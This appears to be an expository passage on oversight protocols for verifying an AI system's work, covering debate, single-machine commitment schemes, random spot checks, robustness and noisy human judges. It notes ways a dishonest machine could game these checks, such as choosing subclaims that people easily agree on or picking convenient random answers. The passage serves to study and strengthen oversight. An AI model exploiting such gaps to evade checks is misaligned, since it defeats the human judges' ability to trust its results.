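If a simple program can play B, a debate may not need a second AI system. Chen and colleagues addressed this possibility in July 2026 with protocols in which a single machine convinces the judge. They point out that debate needs two equally capable systems, properly trained to oppose each other, one of which tells the truth. These conditions may not hold in practice.

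The main protocols are for ε-robust computations, whose result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. Later questions that depend on a changed answer are recomputed, but only the changes made to the oracle's answers count toward ε, not the new questions that result.

The most economical version works as follows.

1. The machine carries out the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
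2. It sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, which it makes with a hash tree. The machine can later reveal any entry and prove that it was on the list, but it can't alter the list without breaking the cryptography.
3. It proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to a yes. The answers are now part of the list, so this is an ordinary mathematical statement that doesn't involve the oracle, and a method from 1992 can prove it with very short messages.
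4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and people answer the same questions.

If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the chance that the judge picks none of the wrong ones is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. If fewer are wrong, the result is still right because the argument is robust. For ε = 1%, the check takes 200 human answers, however long the list is.

The fingerprint protects only against machines with limited computing power. To handle machines with unlimited power, Chen and colleagues use a type of proof in which the judge reads only a few entries and rejects any list that is far from every acceptable one. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the machine must also send checksums at the start. Otherwise it could adjust the earlier parts of the list to fit its later claims.

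### Why a single machine needs some structure

Without robustness, checking answers at random can fail badly. Suppose the result is the XOR of a million answers and the machine falsifies one of them. A judge who checks 1,000 answers at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one, whereas B could identify it in a debate.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove their impossibility result for an oracle that gives random answers, none of which reveals anything about another. The result holds even if the judge can question the machine at length and the machine has limited computing power. They contrast this oracle with other kinds, for which researchers have built the kind of proof that this result rules out.

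The second type of protocol by Chen and colleagues uses an oracle of this more structured kind, a low-degree polynomial. The machine commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) encodes the i-th question and F(i) is the answer to it. The judge picks a random number u, asks the oracle the question G(u), and checks that the answer is F(u).

One such check is enough because two different polynomials of degree D can agree at no more than D points. If even one answer on the list is false, F differs from the correct polynomial at almost every u. The check therefore almost always catches a single error, even in a computation that isn't robust.

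This doesn't work directly with people, because G(u) is almost certainly a code that doesn't correspond to any question in ordinary language. A computer can extend a database to such codes, but a person would have no question to answer. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### Robustness and sensitivity

Li and colleagues show that an ε-robust computation has sensitivity at most 1/ε. If the computation makes l queries, every sensitive block contains more than εl of the answers. Giving every answer a weight of 1/(εl) therefore satisfies the dual program, and the weights add up to the bound, 1/ε.

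The sensitivity can be much lower than 1/ε, because robustness corresponds to giving every answer the same weight. In the example where 66 of 99 papers agree, the majority holds after any 16 errors, so 1/ε is 99/16, or about 6.2, while the sensitivity is 3.9. A judge who samples all the papers equally wastes a third of the checks on papers that A never counted as support.

The difference is larger for the computation that makes 1,000 queries and returns only the first answer. It is robust only for ε below 1/1,000, but its sensitivity is 1, and B checks the first answer every time.

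Neither framework is a special case of the other. The single-machine protocols need a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas A can create its splits during a debate. Chen and colleagues leave open how a single machine could prove its work correct on a task that the judge doesn't know how to describe. They also call for research on which realistic tasks are robust enough.

### When people disagree

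Both papers assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If the judge asks a randomly chosen person instead, an honest A can lose. Suppose 99% of people agree with A about each subclaim at the bottom. A then loses one debate in 100 on average, and it wins all 293 only about 5% of the time.

Allowing A a certain number of defeats doesn't solve this, because A chooses the subclaims. To accommodate an honest A whose subclaims split people 75 to 25, the rules must allow it to lose a quarter of its debates. A dishonest A can choose subclaims on which everyone agrees and lose only one debate in 64.

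One fix is to count the majority opinion as the right answer and ask several people each time. If opinion splits 75 to 25, asking 75 people per debate lets an honest A win all 293 debates at least 97% of the time, but this takes about 22,000 human answers. As with any majority rule, the number of answers needed rises steeply when opinion is nearly even.

Alternatively, A could state a probability for each subclaim, as in the noisy protocol, and the combining rule would turn these into a probability for the claim. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026), a quantum complexity paper, defines fractional block sensitivity for functions whose output can be any number between 0 and 1. Each block counts in proportion to how far it moves the output. For the rule that returns one answer chosen at random, the fractional block sensitivity is 1, which matches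 K.

However, the inputs in that definition are still yes or no. In a noisy debate, A can shift every probability slightly, so that no subclaim is simply false. A suitable definition would use weights t_i such that errors of e_i in the stated probabilities change the result by at most Σ t_i e_i. The sum of the weights would then be an upper bound on K for that split. If B picked subclaims with probability proportional to their weights, the error B found would on average be at least 1/ρ times as large as the error in the claim.

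With ρ = 4 and three levels, an error of 1/3 in the main claim could shrink to an average of about half a percentage point at the bottom level. Detecting an error that small takes on the order of 37,000 human answers. The number of answers needed would grow with ρ^(2d) instead of ρ^d, for the same reason that it grows with K² in the noisy protocol. B would also have to say whether each figure is too high or too low, since errors in opposite directions could otherwise cancel. To do that, B would again need to predict people's answers, so a simple program could no longer fill B's role.

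Using a single machine creates another difficulty, because it would have to draw the random answers itself. With no second debater to supply half of each random number, it could choose convenient answers, just as A could write "not flawed" for ten studies in a row.

The judge could instead fix a random number between 0 and 1 for each question in advance. The entry for a question would be yes if its number is at most the share of people who say yes. This turns the random oracle into a fixed one. To check an entry, the judge only has to find out whether the share is above or below the number. If 75% of people say yes and the number is 0.17, a couple of dozen answers are enough. If the number is 0.749, the judge needs about a million, but such close calls are rare, and a robust computation can tolerate mistakes in them. The computation would have to be robust for nearly every set of random numbers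 the judge might fix.
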